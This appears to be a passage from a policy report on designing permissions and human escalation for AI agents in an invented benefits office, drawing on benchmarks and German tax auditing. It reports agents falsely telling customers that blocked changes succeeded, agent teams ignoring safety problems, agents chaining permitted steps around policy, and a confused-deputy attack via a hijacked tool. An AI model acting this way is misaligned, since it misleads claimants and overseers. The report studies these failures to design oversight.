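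A bigger problem is that a rule program can check whether a field contains "no income change", but not whether the entry is true. If the model that proposes the renewal also fills in that field and supplies the confidence score, the limit depends on the model's own judgement. Surapani and colleagues warn about permissions that rely on information from the model they are supposed to control. In the invented office, ordinary code should compare the tax record with the stored income, and the agent should not be able to edit either.

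AWS also suggests limits that do not depend on a confidence score. The agent could decide SNAP cases but only make recommendations on Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Custom code could send a proposed denial to a supervisor if the household includes a child under five. AWS would also bar the agent from overriding an official's denial.

### The agent's own identity

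If an agent used a caseworker's login, the records would show its actions as the caseworker's. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, advises against this. It recommends giving each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys, listing approved agents in a registry, and refusing access to any agent not on it. CISA (2026), the American civilian cyber security agency, announced the guidance on 1 May.

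The guidance describes a fictional procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made the changes. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone without the authority to do something gets an authorized program to do it.

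The usual remedy is least privilege, which means giving the agent only the access its task requires. Besides removing unneeded tools, Surapani and colleagues would limit the inputs to each tool, the data it returns, and the authority an agent can pass to a helper. The invented agent needs only one figure from the tax record to compare incomes, and a helper agent that reads payslips does not need permission to renew anything.

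The software should check the agent's permissions at every action. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers can exploit an old "allow" decision if a system checks only at the start. Changes inside the office can also make a permission out of date. If an official takes over a case at ten o'clock, the permission the agent received at nine should no longer work.

The guidance also says that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A cautious official could reasonably conclude that this rules out benefit renewals, because the files contain details of people's income, homes and sometimes health. The office can argue that renewing an unchanged benefit is low-risk, but it would be harder to claim that the data is not sensitive.

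### Caps, undoing and chains of small steps

Even a permitted action can do harm if the agent repeats it thousands of times. The invented agent renews 8,200 benefits in an average month, or about 390 per working day. The office could cap renewals at 500 a day, which leaves room for busy days. If a fault in the tax data made every income look unchanged, the agent would stop after 500 renewals and wait for someone to investigate. The daily cap would not catch an error that affected only ten people a day. The office could also block any renewal above the legal maximum for that type of household.

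An action the office can undo needs less checking beforehand. A renewal is easy to reverse while it is only an entry in a database. Once the office has sent the letter and paid the money, reversing the renewal may leave the claimant in debt. The office could hold each day's letters and payments until evening, so an official can cancel the whole batch if something looks wrong.

Several permitted steps can also add up to a forbidden result. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) examined a test in which agents serve airline and shop customers. The airline's policy prohibits changes to basic economy flights but lets passengers upgrade their cabin. It does not say whether a passenger may upgrade and then change the flight. Some agents tried this and others refused.

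The benefits office could have a similar problem if it let the agent update the income on file from a new payslip. The agent could update the figure, find that the file matches the payslip, and renew at the old rate. Each step looks harmless, but together they hide a change in income. Rule 4 prevents this by requiring a comparison between the new income and the income the office used when it last set the amount. More generally, an agent should not be able to edit the facts that its own limits depend on.

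Tools can also block some chains of actions. Cao also found gaps in the shop's policy, but once an agent had modified an order, the tools rejected further changes. Ambiguities affected seven of the 50 airline tasks and none of the 114 shop tasks. The shop's policy was also simpler, so the tools may not explain the whole difference.

These measures work for chains a designer has thought of. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism that limits what an agent can accomplish by combining information from permitted steps. For example, an agent that may read files and write letters could put one claimant's details in another's letter. The office can block known combinations, but it still needs to review samples to catch those it did not foresee.

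### What resists encoding

Suppose the law lets claimants reply late if they have "good cause". A programmer could list hospital stays and bereavements, but the list would never be complete. The word "reasonable" causes the same problem. *From Alignment to Access Control* concludes that fuzzy policies can be enforced only by methods that are sometimes wrong, such as asking another model.

The office can avoid defining "good cause" by encoding the situation in which it matters, with a rule that sends every late reply to an official. This takes officials some extra time, because they also see late replies that offer no excuse.

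Sometimes even the situation is hard for code to detect. Rule 5 covers anything the form does not ask about, such as a handwritten note on the third page of an upload. Ordinary code cannot reliably understand such a note, and a language model might miss it. Escalating every document with free text would be safer, but it could easily use up the officials' 150 spare hours. Rule 5 therefore limits the agent less reliably than the ban on changing bank details does, even though both are on the same list.

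Rules that look precise can also have gaps. Cao found 17 ambiguities in the two policies by reading them, before looking at what any agent had done. For each clause, Cao asked whether it covers a given situation and its edge cases, how it combines with other clauses, and what it assumes. An agency can do this before it writes any code. The people responsible for the policy should settle the ambiguities, because otherwise the choice of model may determine how the agency interprets the law.

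The code may also contain mistakes that tests don't reveal. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, found such a mistake in a program for a tax case about Alice and her dependent father, Bob. Each should have counted for a $2,000 exemption. The program counted Bob twice and Alice not at all, so it still reached the correct total of $4,000. The same logic would give nothing to a taxpayer with no dependants. An agency should therefore test many kinds of household and have someone who knows the law read the coded rules.

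### When the policy changes

Suppose that from 1 April income from fostering no longer counts towards a claimant's total. The office has to change the rule and decide which version applies to a case that arrived in March and is still open. By law, the answer may depend on the date of the claim or the date of the decision. Before the change, staff can run past cases through both versions and read the ones where the results differ. They should recheck escalated cases that are waiting for an official, and record which version applied to each decision.

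When a rule changes, the prompt, the tools and the outside check have to change together. If only the check is updated, the agent will keep proposing actions under the old rule, and the office may get many unnecessary escalations. Updating only the prompt leaves the check enforcing the old rule. IMDA added advice on managing changes to the May 2026 version of its framework, because small changes can have outsized effects in complex systems. Surapani and colleagues would also require new approval when an agent gains a tool or a tool's description changes, since either can widen what the agent can do without anyone editing its code.

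Fixing a policy one problem case at a time can lead to inconsistent rulings. The maintainers of the test that Cao examined did this in a later version, and two tasks ended up with opposite answers under the same airline clause. A single sentence in the policy would have settled both tasks and any future ones.

### How well do agents follow written policies?

Hard limits cover only part of a policy manual, and an agent working within them still has to find the right rule and apply it. *RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on this with 240 cases in six fields, including tax and procurement. The models, which had to search through rule documents and case files, scored between 27% and 55% overall. The best, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored about 86% on tax but only 27% on procurement, so an agency cannot assume that success in one area carries over to another. Even when the models were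 given the relevant rules, none scored above about 60% overall.

Agents also skip steps. *MANTRA* (2026) ran six models five times each on 285 tasks with written procedures, and none complied very reliably. In 76% of the failed checks, the agent had left out a required step. Weaker models often changed a record before reading anything. A check outside the agent can help by refusing a renewal until the software has recorded that the agent fetched the tax data.

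Scores like these should be read with caution because the tests can be wrong. Xiao and Cai found errors in all nine of the older policy tests they audited. In one set of 96 tax questions, the scoring program deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as nearly $26 million. Fixing this raised the share of accepted answers by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models. Another test gave full marks to replies that stated the right cost but the wrong conclusion about whether the budget covered it. The audit did not include *RuleTrek* or *MANTRA*.

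*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, October 2026) tested what happens when a system refuses an agent's action. It ran 19 models on 41 office tasks, three times each, in a simulated company, using the commercial product Era by Eon. Software between the agent and the company's systems blocked every change and, in most tasks, notified the agent. Of the runs that produced an answer, 40% contained a violation. The four best models had violations in 22% to 24% of such runs. Violations would probably be less common in ordinary work, because many of the tasks contained misleading records or pressure from a user.

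Only 13 runs involved an action that a stated policy forbade, but 290 involved a false claim, typically the agent telling a customer or colleague that a blocked change had gone through. In the benefits office, a hard limit could stop a renewal while the agent still wrote to tell the claimant that it had happened. The claimant would have a letter much like Pintarich's. To prevent this, the office should not let the agent write confirmations. Ordinary software can send a standard letter once the database shows the renewal.

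## When should the agent stop and escalate?

Permissions determine what an agent can never do. Even for permitted actions, the agent needs triggers, which are conditions that make it stop and send a case to an official. In the invented benefits office, 1,500 of the month's 10,000 renewals must go to an official regardless. For the other 8,500, the office has to decide when a review is worth an official's time.

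### Triggers and what they miss

The easiest escalation trigger to enforce is the category of decision. When the agent asks to end a benefit, ordinary code can send the case to an official without knowing anything about the claimant. But if the agent wrongly treats a household as unchanged after someone has moved out, the case is categorized as a routine renewal and goes through without an official reviewing it.

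A limit on the amount is just as easy to check, but it misses errors that are small for the agency and large for the claimant, such as $40 missing from a week's food money. It also misses small errors that add up. If a fault underpays 2,000 households by $15 each, the agency owes them $30,000, yet no single payment looks unusual. Splitting a payment also defeats the limit, since three payments of $400 would each pass a $1,000 limit despite totaling $1,200.

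Many organisations require approval for actions they cannot undo, but doing nothing can also be irreversible. Suppose a claimant has until 30 June to claim arrears, and the agent leaves the file waiting for a document until July. An escalation rule that applies only to the agent's actions would not catch this, so the office also needs a deadline on every open case.

Conflicting evidence is another common reason to escalate. Code can compare a payslip with a tax record and escalate if they disagree. But if an employer reported the same wrong figure to the claimant and the tax office, the records will match and the code won't escalate. A strict comparison also causes pointless escalations, for instance when a street appears as "St" in one file and "Street" in another.

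A low-confidence trigger relies on the agent's estimate of how likely it is to be right. It can catch problems that nobody wrote a rule for, but it fails when the agent is confident but wrong.

A novelty trigger escalates cases unlike those the agent has handled before, such as a claimant's first income from abroad. It depends on what the file contains, so it can miss a change in the law. When the law stops counting fostering income, the right answer for foster families changes even though their files look the same.

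A claimant's request to speak to a person is a valuable trigger for escalation, because claimants often know things that are not in their files. However, people who do not understand the letter they were sent, or who are afraid of drawing attention to themselves, may never ask. Someone the agent has overpaid has little reason to ask. The agent also has to recognise the request, which may be a line in a note asking somebody to ring.

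Random selection sends a fixed share of cases to an official whether or not anything looks wrong, so it can catch problems nobody foresaw. If the office picked 2% of the 8,200 renewals that the agent settles alone each month, officials would spend 41 more hours a month reviewing 164 cases. The results would show how often the agent is wrong when no other trigger fires. Random selection is poor at finding rare errors, though. If the agent gets one renewal in 1,000 wrong, the sample will include such a case about once every six months.

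The office can combine all these triggers, but their false alarms add up. Five triggers that each wrongly flag a different 2% of the routine renewals would produce 820 extra cases. Those would take 205 hours, but the officials have only 150 to spare.

### What is a review worth?

The basic rule for when to ask goes back to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 analysed pattern-recognition systems that can "reject" an input instead of classifying it. In a benefits office, a rejected case goes to a person, who costs money and also makes mistakes. The rule then needs four quantities:

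- *p* is the chance that the agent's decision is wrong.
- *q* is the chance that the decision is still wrong after an official's review.
- *r* is the cost of the review.
- *L* is the cost of a wrong decision, including the harm to the claimant.

If the agent acts alone, the expected cost is *pL*. If it escalates, the office pays *r* and still faces an expected cost of *qL* from errors that survive the review. Escalating is therefore cheaper when *r* + *qL* < *pL*, which rearranges to:

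*p* − *q* > *r*/*L*

The left side is how much the review reduces the chance of error, and the right side is how large that reduction must be to justify the review.

Suppose that 15 minutes of an official's time costs $10, a wrong renewal costs $500, and 1% of decisions are still wrong after review. Then *r*/*L* is 0.02, and the agent should escalate when *p* is above 0.03. At *p* = 0.05, acting alone costs $25 on average and escalating costs $15. At *p* = 0.02, escalating still costs $15, but acting alone costs $10.

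The threshold changes with the stakes, as the table shows for the same $10 review and 1% error rate.

| Case | Cost of a wrong decision | Escalate when the agent's chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|
| A small underpayment that is easy to correct | $50 | 21% |
| An ordinary renewal | $500 | 3% |
| A household close to eviction | $5,000 | 1.2% |

A single threshold for every case is therefore hard to justify. For example, Amazon's design for food benefits lets the agent approve a renewal at 92% confidence. With the review cost and official error rate used here, that threshold would be right only if a wrong renewal cost about $143.

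*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves a simpler version of the rule, in which the reviewer is always right. That assumption sets *q* to zero, which would lower the invented office's threshold from 3% to 2%. Officials would then get some cases where their review would not improve the decision enough to justify its cost.

If an official always copies the agent's decision, *q* equals *p* and the left side of the rule is zero, so escalation is never worthwhile. At *p* = 0.30, acting alone costs $150 and escalating costs $160, because the office also pays for a review that changes nothing. If the official catches half of the agent's errors and adds none, escalation is worthwhile only when *p* is above 4%. If the official catches only a tenth of them, *p* must be above 20%. The rule therefore implies that an office with careless reviewers should escalate less, although improving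 the reviews would usually be better. The office should measure its officials' actual error rate before relying on a figure like 1%.

The rule also requires the agency to assign a value to harm. If the agency counts only its own money, underpaying a claimant looks like a saving. The agency should also count the claimant's wait as a drawback of review, and that wait grows once officials have no spare time.

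### Does 97% confidence mean 97% accuracy?

A threshold is useful only if the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right, a property known as calibration. If an agent reports 97% confidence in its decision on each of 1,000 renewals, about 30 decisions should be wrong. If 80 are wrong, the agent is overconfident. The model may write the confidence figure when asked, or software may compute it from the probabilities the model assigns to its words.

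DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that a constant bias in these estimates has the same effect as moving the threshold. Suppose the invented agent overstates its accuracy by four percentage points. It then estimates a 2% chance of error for a renewal whose true chance is 6%, so it goes ahead at an expected cost of $30 instead of escalating for $15.

The office can correct such a bias by checking how often the agent was right at each level of stated confidence, but this takes many carefully reviewed cases. If the true error rate is 3%, a sample of 100 renewals could easily contain one error or five, so it is too small to distinguish a good agent from a mediocre one.

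Even a perfectly calibrated agent can be useless for choosing which cases to escalate. If it is wrong in 4% of renewals and reports 96% confidence in every one, its confidence figures are correct but do not help the office find the errors. If the agent had to escalate every case with more than a 3% chance of error, it would escalate all 8,500.

Good calibration overall can also hide unequal treatment. For example, the agent might report 98% confidence in each of 900 renewals, but get 8 of the 800 from employees wrong and 10 of the 100 from self-employed people. Those 18 errors are exactly 2% of the total, so the agent looks perfectly calibrated. None of the cases goes to an official, although self-employed claimants face a 10% chance of error, far above the threshold.

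DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found errors that cancel out in this way across tasks. On average, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80%, close to the true figure of 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by 38 percentage points on one set of loan applications and overestimated it by 27 on one set of Wikipedia comments.

The benefits office should therefore check calibration separately for each large group of claimants. Correcting the estimates for self-employed people would send more of them to an official, so they would get fewer wrong decisions but wait longer. To reduce both problems, the office would need better records of their income.

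### Taking the official's abilities into account

So far *q* has been a single number, but officials are better at some cases than others. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of being wrong about each of two renewals. One includes a blurred payslip, and an official who phones the employer can cut the chance of error to 1%. That review prevents $45 of expected harm for $10. The other includes a payslip in a language nobody in the office reads, and the official would still be wrong 9% of the time, so the same $10 prevents only $5 of harm. A confidence threshold treats the two cases alike, although the second payslip needs a translator.

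Methods for "learning to defer" estimate such differences from data. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed the idea in 2018. Their model can pass a case to an outside decision maker, and its training accounts for where that person tends to be wrong or biased. In 2020, Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag showed how to use samples of an expert's past decisions to train a classifier together with a "rejector", which assigns each case to either the classifier or the expert.

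An agency would struggle to collect the data this method needs. It must have cases for which it knows the agent's answer, the official's answer and the correct answer, but officials normally see only the escalated cases. Having officials review a random sample of the other cases can fill part of the gap. The estimates also go out of date when staff or rules change. If officials were often wrong about whether claimants had good cause for a late reply, the method might learn to leave those cases to the agent, even where the law requires an official to decide.

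Reviewers may also fail on the same cases as the agent. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) tested a junior language model that could escalate programming tasks to a senior one. The senior model was less reliable on the harder tasks, so escalation helped much less than it would have with a perfect reviewer. The paper also found that as confidently wrong answers became more common, the escalation rate fell, even though more cases needed help. This was a small test with one pair of models, and a human official may well have different weaknesses.

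### Do language models ask for help when they should?

Experiments suggest that models often do not ask for help when they should. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) withholds information that a task requires and gives the model a tool for asking a human. Models solved 75% to 89% of tasks within three attempts when they had complete information, but only 4% to 24% when they had to judge whether to ask. The benchmark also penalises needless questions, because an agent that asks fifty questions per task is slower than a person doing the work. No model both asked enough questions and chose them well, though training one mid-sized model with a reward for good questions improved its judgement.

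DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on records of human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. In most runs it also received a hint about how accurate a simple rule was in similar cases. The researchers compared cases with different hints to estimate the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time.

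That level was about 53% for GPT-5-mini but 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. For two other models, the estimate was above 100%, so they would escalate most cases even if they were always right. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted the result. In the invented office, where ordinary renewals call for 97% confidence, an agent that behaved like GPT-5-mini would settle almost every case alone. Switching to another model in the same family could then send officials more cases than they can handle, even though nobody had changed the policy.

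Some models made better choices when they were told how much worse a wrong action was than escalating. The researchers set the ratio at four to one, which means a model should act only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. With this information, GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices rose from 65% to 76%, and more reasoning raised it to 87%. The small model Qwen3.5-9B rose only from 62% to 64% with the information alone, but it reached 79% when it could also reason at length before answering.

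The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-9B to write out the cost calculation. It made the right choice in nearly every case, even on film recommendations, which it had not been trained on. However, the calculation relied on the accuracy figure in the hint. Without a hint, the model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and chose correctly only about 84% of the time. When a wrong action cost four times as much as escalating, that share fell to between 48% and 68%. The model had learned to apply the rule but not to estimate its own accuracy. A benefits office would have to supply that estimate from its own reviewed cases.

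Most of the eight models were small, and much stronger ones are now available, so the exact percentages may be out of date. But the differences between models in the same family are still a good reason for an agency to test a model's escalation behaviour before using it and again after every upgrade.

### When several agents share a case

An agency might split a renewal among several agents, with one reading documents, another comparing incomes and another writing letters. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming task to a single agent and to a team of one project manager and eight programmers. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model.

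The agents' task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The researchers made it impossible to meet both goals so they could see which one the agents would sacrifice.

Teams of agents sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's software caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but five points or less for two weaker models.

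The transcripts suggest a reason, which the researchers call diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams ran the complete program less often, so they were less likely to discover that it would miss patients. When they did discover the problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. In a statistical analysis, differences in testing, discovering and fixing problems accounted for 84% of the gap.

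The researchers tried several remedies, including an escalation rule that required any programmer agent that came across a safety concern to report it to the manager agent. The rule did not close the gap, probably because an agent has to find a problem before it can escalate it, and these agents seldom tested the whole system. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing up the work, and one agent was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change any part of it.

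The results varied by task. When the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, three points, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the difference. The manager was also a model, so the experiment did not test escalation to a person.

The findings still give the benefits office a reason to make one agent, or ordinary code, responsible for checking the whole renewal. Otherwise, the agent that reads payslips might see the wrong name on one and leave the problem to the agent that compares incomes. The second agent cannot notice the mistake if it receives only the income figure.

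### Escalation rules in German tax law

An agency looking for an escalation design to copy will find few clear descriptions. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public documents about agents, mostly research papers. Seven described escalation clearly, 43 described it partially, ten left it unclear and three showed that it was absent. By comparison, 40 clearly described the tools through which agents act. Shi and DiFranzo argue that a handover is meaningful only if people know what triggers it, who receives the case, what evidence that person gets and whether the action stops. A single researcher coded the documents, and some systems may have controls that their documents do not mention.

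German tax law is unusually explicit and combines several of the triggers described above, although it concerns conventional software, not AI agents. Under section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code, a tax office may assess tax fully automatically unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. The law also requires returns that could be assessed automatically to include a field where taxpayers can explain why they think an official should look at their case, and filling in that field counts as such a reason. The software only has to detect whether the field is empty, which is much more reliable than asking a language model to spot a request somewhere in a letter.

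Section 88(5) allows tax offices to use a risk filter to find other returns that need attention. It sets four minimum conditions:

- Officials must review the cases that the filter selects.
- Officials must be able to select cases themselves.
- A sufficient number of cases must go to officials at random for a comprehensive review.
- The authorities must regularly check whether the system achieves its aims.

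The authorities must keep the filter's details secret if publishing them could endanger consistent and lawful taxation. Secrecy makes it harder for people to write returns that avoid review, but also harder for outsiders to find out whether the filter treats groups of taxpayers fairly.

Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), a report by the state auditors of Rhineland-Palatinate, explains that the filter checks returns for potential risks, such as an item that a taxpayer has declared for the first time or a figure that differs greatly from the previous year's. If it finds none, the software can issue the assessment without any official seeing the return. Otherwise, the software lists points to check, and officials normally look only at those.

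Officials still handle most returns. The fully automated share of income tax assessments was 12.9% in 2022, 14.3% in 2023 and 16.7% in 2024, according to the federal government's answer to a parliamentary question (Bundesregierung's *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2024*, 2025). In Baden-Württemberg the share was 18% in 2025, and the state's finance ministry said that this processing used no AI (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Steuerverwaltung*, 2026). The proportions are almost reversed in the invented office, where the agent settles 82% of cases and escalates 18%.

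Some German cases reach an official only because of technical limits. Sächsischer Rechnungshof's *Unterhaltsleistungen* (2023), an audit in Saxony, describes a form for maintenance payments that the scanning system could not process. Any paper return with this form went to an official, even if the filter found no risk. Rechnungshof Baden-Württemberg (2020) found that the filter could check at most seven rental properties per return, so officials had to assess landlords with eight or more without its help. The auditors compared error rates and concluded that the filter basically worked, so they recommended extending it to all rental properties.

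### What auditors found in the tax offices

The random sample is supposed to show what the filter misses, but officials did not review it properly. Rhineland-Palatinate's auditors found that officials had handled 293 (60%) of 488 randomly selected assessments deficiently. Officials had taken steps to establish the facts in only one case in five and checked the random cases no more thoroughly than the others. The net result was more than €175,000 in uncollected tax.

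This also affects how well the authorities can judge the filter, because their evaluations rely mostly on the random cases. If an official overlooks an error in one of these cases, the return counts as correct in the data, and the filter looks more accurate than it is. Missed errors make the estimate of *p* in the cost rule too low, so the agency may escalate fewer cases.

The state tax authority replied that officials had handled most of these cases before receiving training, and that they were now correcting more returns. The state had also cut its random selection rate from 3% to 2%, in line with the rest of Germany. It makes more than 1.3 million income tax assessments a year, so 2% is still about 26,000 cases. Reviewing fewer cases thoroughly would probably reveal more than reviewing many superficially.

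Auditors in Bavaria and Berlin reported similar problems. According to ORH's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025), a follow-up by Bavaria's state auditors, the finance ministry decided against special quality teams, which only North Rhine-Westphalia has, for the random cases. It chose to raise the subject in training and at a conference for managers. The auditors concluded that the ministry had largely addressed their concerns, but the follow-up gives no new error rate to show whether reviews improved.

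Tax offices also sort taxpayers into risk classes, which influence how closely officials check a return and how easily it can pass automatically. In Rhineland-Palatinate, officials must reconsider a taxpayer's class when the filter flags a risk of lost tax, according to Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Einteilung von Einkommensteuerfällen in Risikoklassen als Bestandteil des Risikomanagements* (2021). Bavaria's auditors considered the risk-class model so flawed that they wanted the state to suspend it until someone had established whether it was worth the cost.

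Baden-Württemberg's tax offices had a different problem with their lists of cases to monitor, such as provisional assessments and cases close to a legal time limit. These lists are separate from the risk filter, and officials must check every entry at least once a year and record the result. Rechnungshof Baden-Württemberg's *Umgang der Steuerverwaltung mit digitalen Prüflisten (MÜSt-Übersichten)* (2024) found such a record for only 29% of about 110,000 entries in eight offices. The auditors also examined 1,605 older income tax entries and found that 88% no longer needed monitoring, often because officials had not closed them. Officials could easily overlook the entries that still mattered among so many obsolete ones.

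In 63 of the cases the auditors examined, a tax office failed to assess the tax before the time limit expired at the end of 2022. The software then automatically deleted the entries, whether or not an official had checked them. An escalated benefit case should stay open until an official decides it, even after a deadline has passed.

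## What should happen between escalation and the official's decision?

Suppose a claimant in the invented benefits office normally earns $1,400 a month, but the tax record shows $2,300 for May. The claimant has written that the extra $900 was wages owed from an old job. The agent is not allowed to renew a benefit when income has changed, so it proposes ending the benefit and escalates the case. The office has to get the case to someone with the power to decide it before the current award runs out on 30 June, and the claimant's payments should not change in the meantime.

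### Freezing the case

*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) sets out a detailed protocol for this stage. It is an Internet-Draft, an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force and not a standard, and it expires in March 2027. Sato's company runs a hotel booking system, and some of the protocol's details suit hotel bookings better than government benefits.

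The protocol relies on a control program outside the agent. Once the agent escalates a case, the program rejects every attempt to change it, even if policy would normally allow the change. The agent can still read the file and plan. If another problem turns up during the wait, such as a report that a child has left home, the program adds it to the existing request and sends the official the new version, so two officials do not end up deciding the same case.

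The freeze covers the agent's whole session, so the office should give each claimant a separate session. Otherwise a single disputed payslip could hold up hundreds of routine renewals. The freeze may also prevent the agent from asking the claimant for a missing document, such as proof of the old wages, which would leave the official with an incomplete case. The agent should therefore collect what it can before it escalates.

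The freeze needs to apply to other software too. A payment program that stops every award on its expiry date would end this benefit on 30 June even if the agent did nothing.

Sato warns that anyone who can trigger escalations can use them to delay a case, and proposes limiting how many a single agent session can raise. An agency can't limit claimants in the same way, because they may have a right to ask for a human.

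### Finding someone who can decide

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a different system, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, in which software checks each action of a registered agent against legal documents written in a form the software can execute. They stress that a decision affecting a person's rights must come from the officer who holds the statutory power. The benefits office should therefore send each case to an official with the legal authority to decide it, not simply to whoever is free. An IT contractor on call might answer fastest but has no power to end a benefit. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about software projects, that escalating a decision cannot produce an accountable answer if nobody can name the decision's owner.

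Because officials go on holiday and miss messages, Sato's protocol gives each case an ordered list of people to contact. If a message fails to reach the first person, the program contacts the next one at once. If the message arrives but the person does not answer in time, the program must notify the next person within 30 seconds. An official who needs longer can defer once, for no more than the original time limit. The program may send up to three reminders, which can state the time left but may not use other urgent language.

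The protocol allows time limits as short as 60 seconds, but a benefits decision needs far longer. If the invented office lists three people and gives each of them two working days, the agent must escalate at least six working days before the award runs out so that the deputies also have their full time to act.

Every deputy needs the same legal power as the first official. Sato's program accepts decisions only from people on the list and checks their digital signatures, but it cannot verify that the list is correct. If a deputy's delegation lapsed in May, the program could still accept that deputy's decision in June, even though a court would not. Sato leaves the officials' duties to a later document, including what should happen when they do not respond and how to distinguish genuine from nominal oversight.

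### How long will the case wait?

At 15 minutes per case, the five officials' 600 hours are enough for 2,400 cases a month. The 1,800 escalated cases are therefore a 75% load. That sounds comfortable, but waiting times do not rise in proportion to load. In the simplest queueing model, cases arrive at random and one person reviews them, taking longer over some than others. The average wait before a review starts is:

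wait = review time × load / (1 − load)

At 75% load, the wait is three review times, or 45 minutes. At 95%, it is 19 review times, or 4 hours and 45 minutes. At 100%, the queue keeps growing because officials can't make up any time they spend idle.

*SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, uses a version of this model in which several people share a queue. The table compares five officials who each have their own queue with five who share one. It gives waits in working time set aside for reviews.

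| Escalated cases a month | Load | Average wait, separate queues | Average wait, shared queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 75% | 45 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 2,160 | 90% | 2 hours 15 minutes | 23 minutes |
| 2,280 | 95% | 4 hours 45 minutes | 53 minutes |
| 2,400 | 100% | No limit | No limit |

Sharing a queue helps because no official sits idle while a colleague has cases waiting. It works only if each of the five officials has the authority to decide any case in the queue.

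These waits are short because the model assumes that arrivals are spread over the month. If the agent processed every renewal on the first day, 1,800 cases would arrive almost at once, and the last claimant would wait about three-quarters of the month, even though the load would still be 75%. The office can avoid this by giving the agent a few hundred renewals each day.

*SARC* concludes from the model that an agency cannot choose an escalation threshold without also deciding how many reviewers to employ. It also concludes that escalation can fail even when reviewers are below full load, if the average wait is longer than the time in which someone can still reverse the action.

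The model also assumes that officials work at the same pace however many cases are waiting. *Queue & AI* (2026) drops that assumption. When more cases are waiting, each minute spent on one delays more of the others, so officials have a reason to check less. If escalations rose to 3,000 a month, the invented office could keep its load at 75% by cutting each review to nine minutes. Managers would see a manageable queue while every claimant got less attention, so they should also track the time officials spend on each case.

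*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable load per reviewer. If the load exceeds that maximum, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or get more reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) also caps what enters human review, and notes that a cap based on estimated review times needs a safety margin in case the estimates are too low. The invented office might set its cap at 2,160 cases, or 90% of capacity. But awards still expire while the agent is paused, so a cap protects claimants only if the office can send the excess cases elsewhere, such as to trained staff in another team.

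Sato's protocol is designed to detect tired reviewers directly. It computes a "readiness score" from signs such as faster answers, long runs of identical decisions and hours worked. If the score is low and there is another warning sign, such as three approvals in a row in under 10 seconds each, the official must stop approving cases for 30 minutes by default. In the benefits office, this would catch someone clicking through the queue but probably not someone who spends two minutes on a case that needs 15. An official who correctly approves ten easy cases in a row would also get a lower score. Sato reports no test of the thresholds and acknowledges that they still need adjusting for different countries' workplace laws.

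### What if nobody decides in time?

Suppose 30 June arrives and the case is still in the queue. Sato requires the agency to have chosen a default in advance, so that the software does not choose one itself. The protocol allows some actions to be approved automatically if they pass the policy check, but never those the agency has marked as high-value. *SARC* instead treats the action as denied. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, Amazon's guidance for its cloud customers, also recommends a safe fallback, typically blocking the action.

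Blocking the agent can sometimes harm the claimant. Here the agent has proposed ending the benefit, so blocking it avoids a wrongful termination. If the agent had proposed a renewal, blocking it could let the award expire. The office has to choose its default based on how it affects the claimant's payments.

| Default on 30 June | Result | Who bears the cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the agent's proposal | The benefit ends | The claimant, who may miss a rent payment although no official has decided anything |
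| Refuse renewal until someone decides | The benefit ends | The claimant, even in cases where the agent had proposed renewal |
| Keep paying the present benefit | The benefit continues | The office, if the claimant no longer qualifies; the claimant, if the office later reclaims the money or the benefit should have gone up |

For renewals, the best default is usually to continue the current benefit until the official decides. If the benefit is $600 a month, a month's delay costs the office at most $600, whereas a household without savings could lose its home if payments stopped. Stopping payments would also save the office money whenever its queue grew, so managers would have less reason to shorten it.

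If payments continue until an official decides, someone who no longer qualifies gains from a long queue, so officials should see cases with large possible overpayments early. The office also needs legal authority to pay after the award expires, and it should tell the claimant that the payment is provisional. Where the law allows, it should not reclaim money that it overpaid only because its officials were slow. First-time applicants have no current benefit to keep, so this default does not help them.

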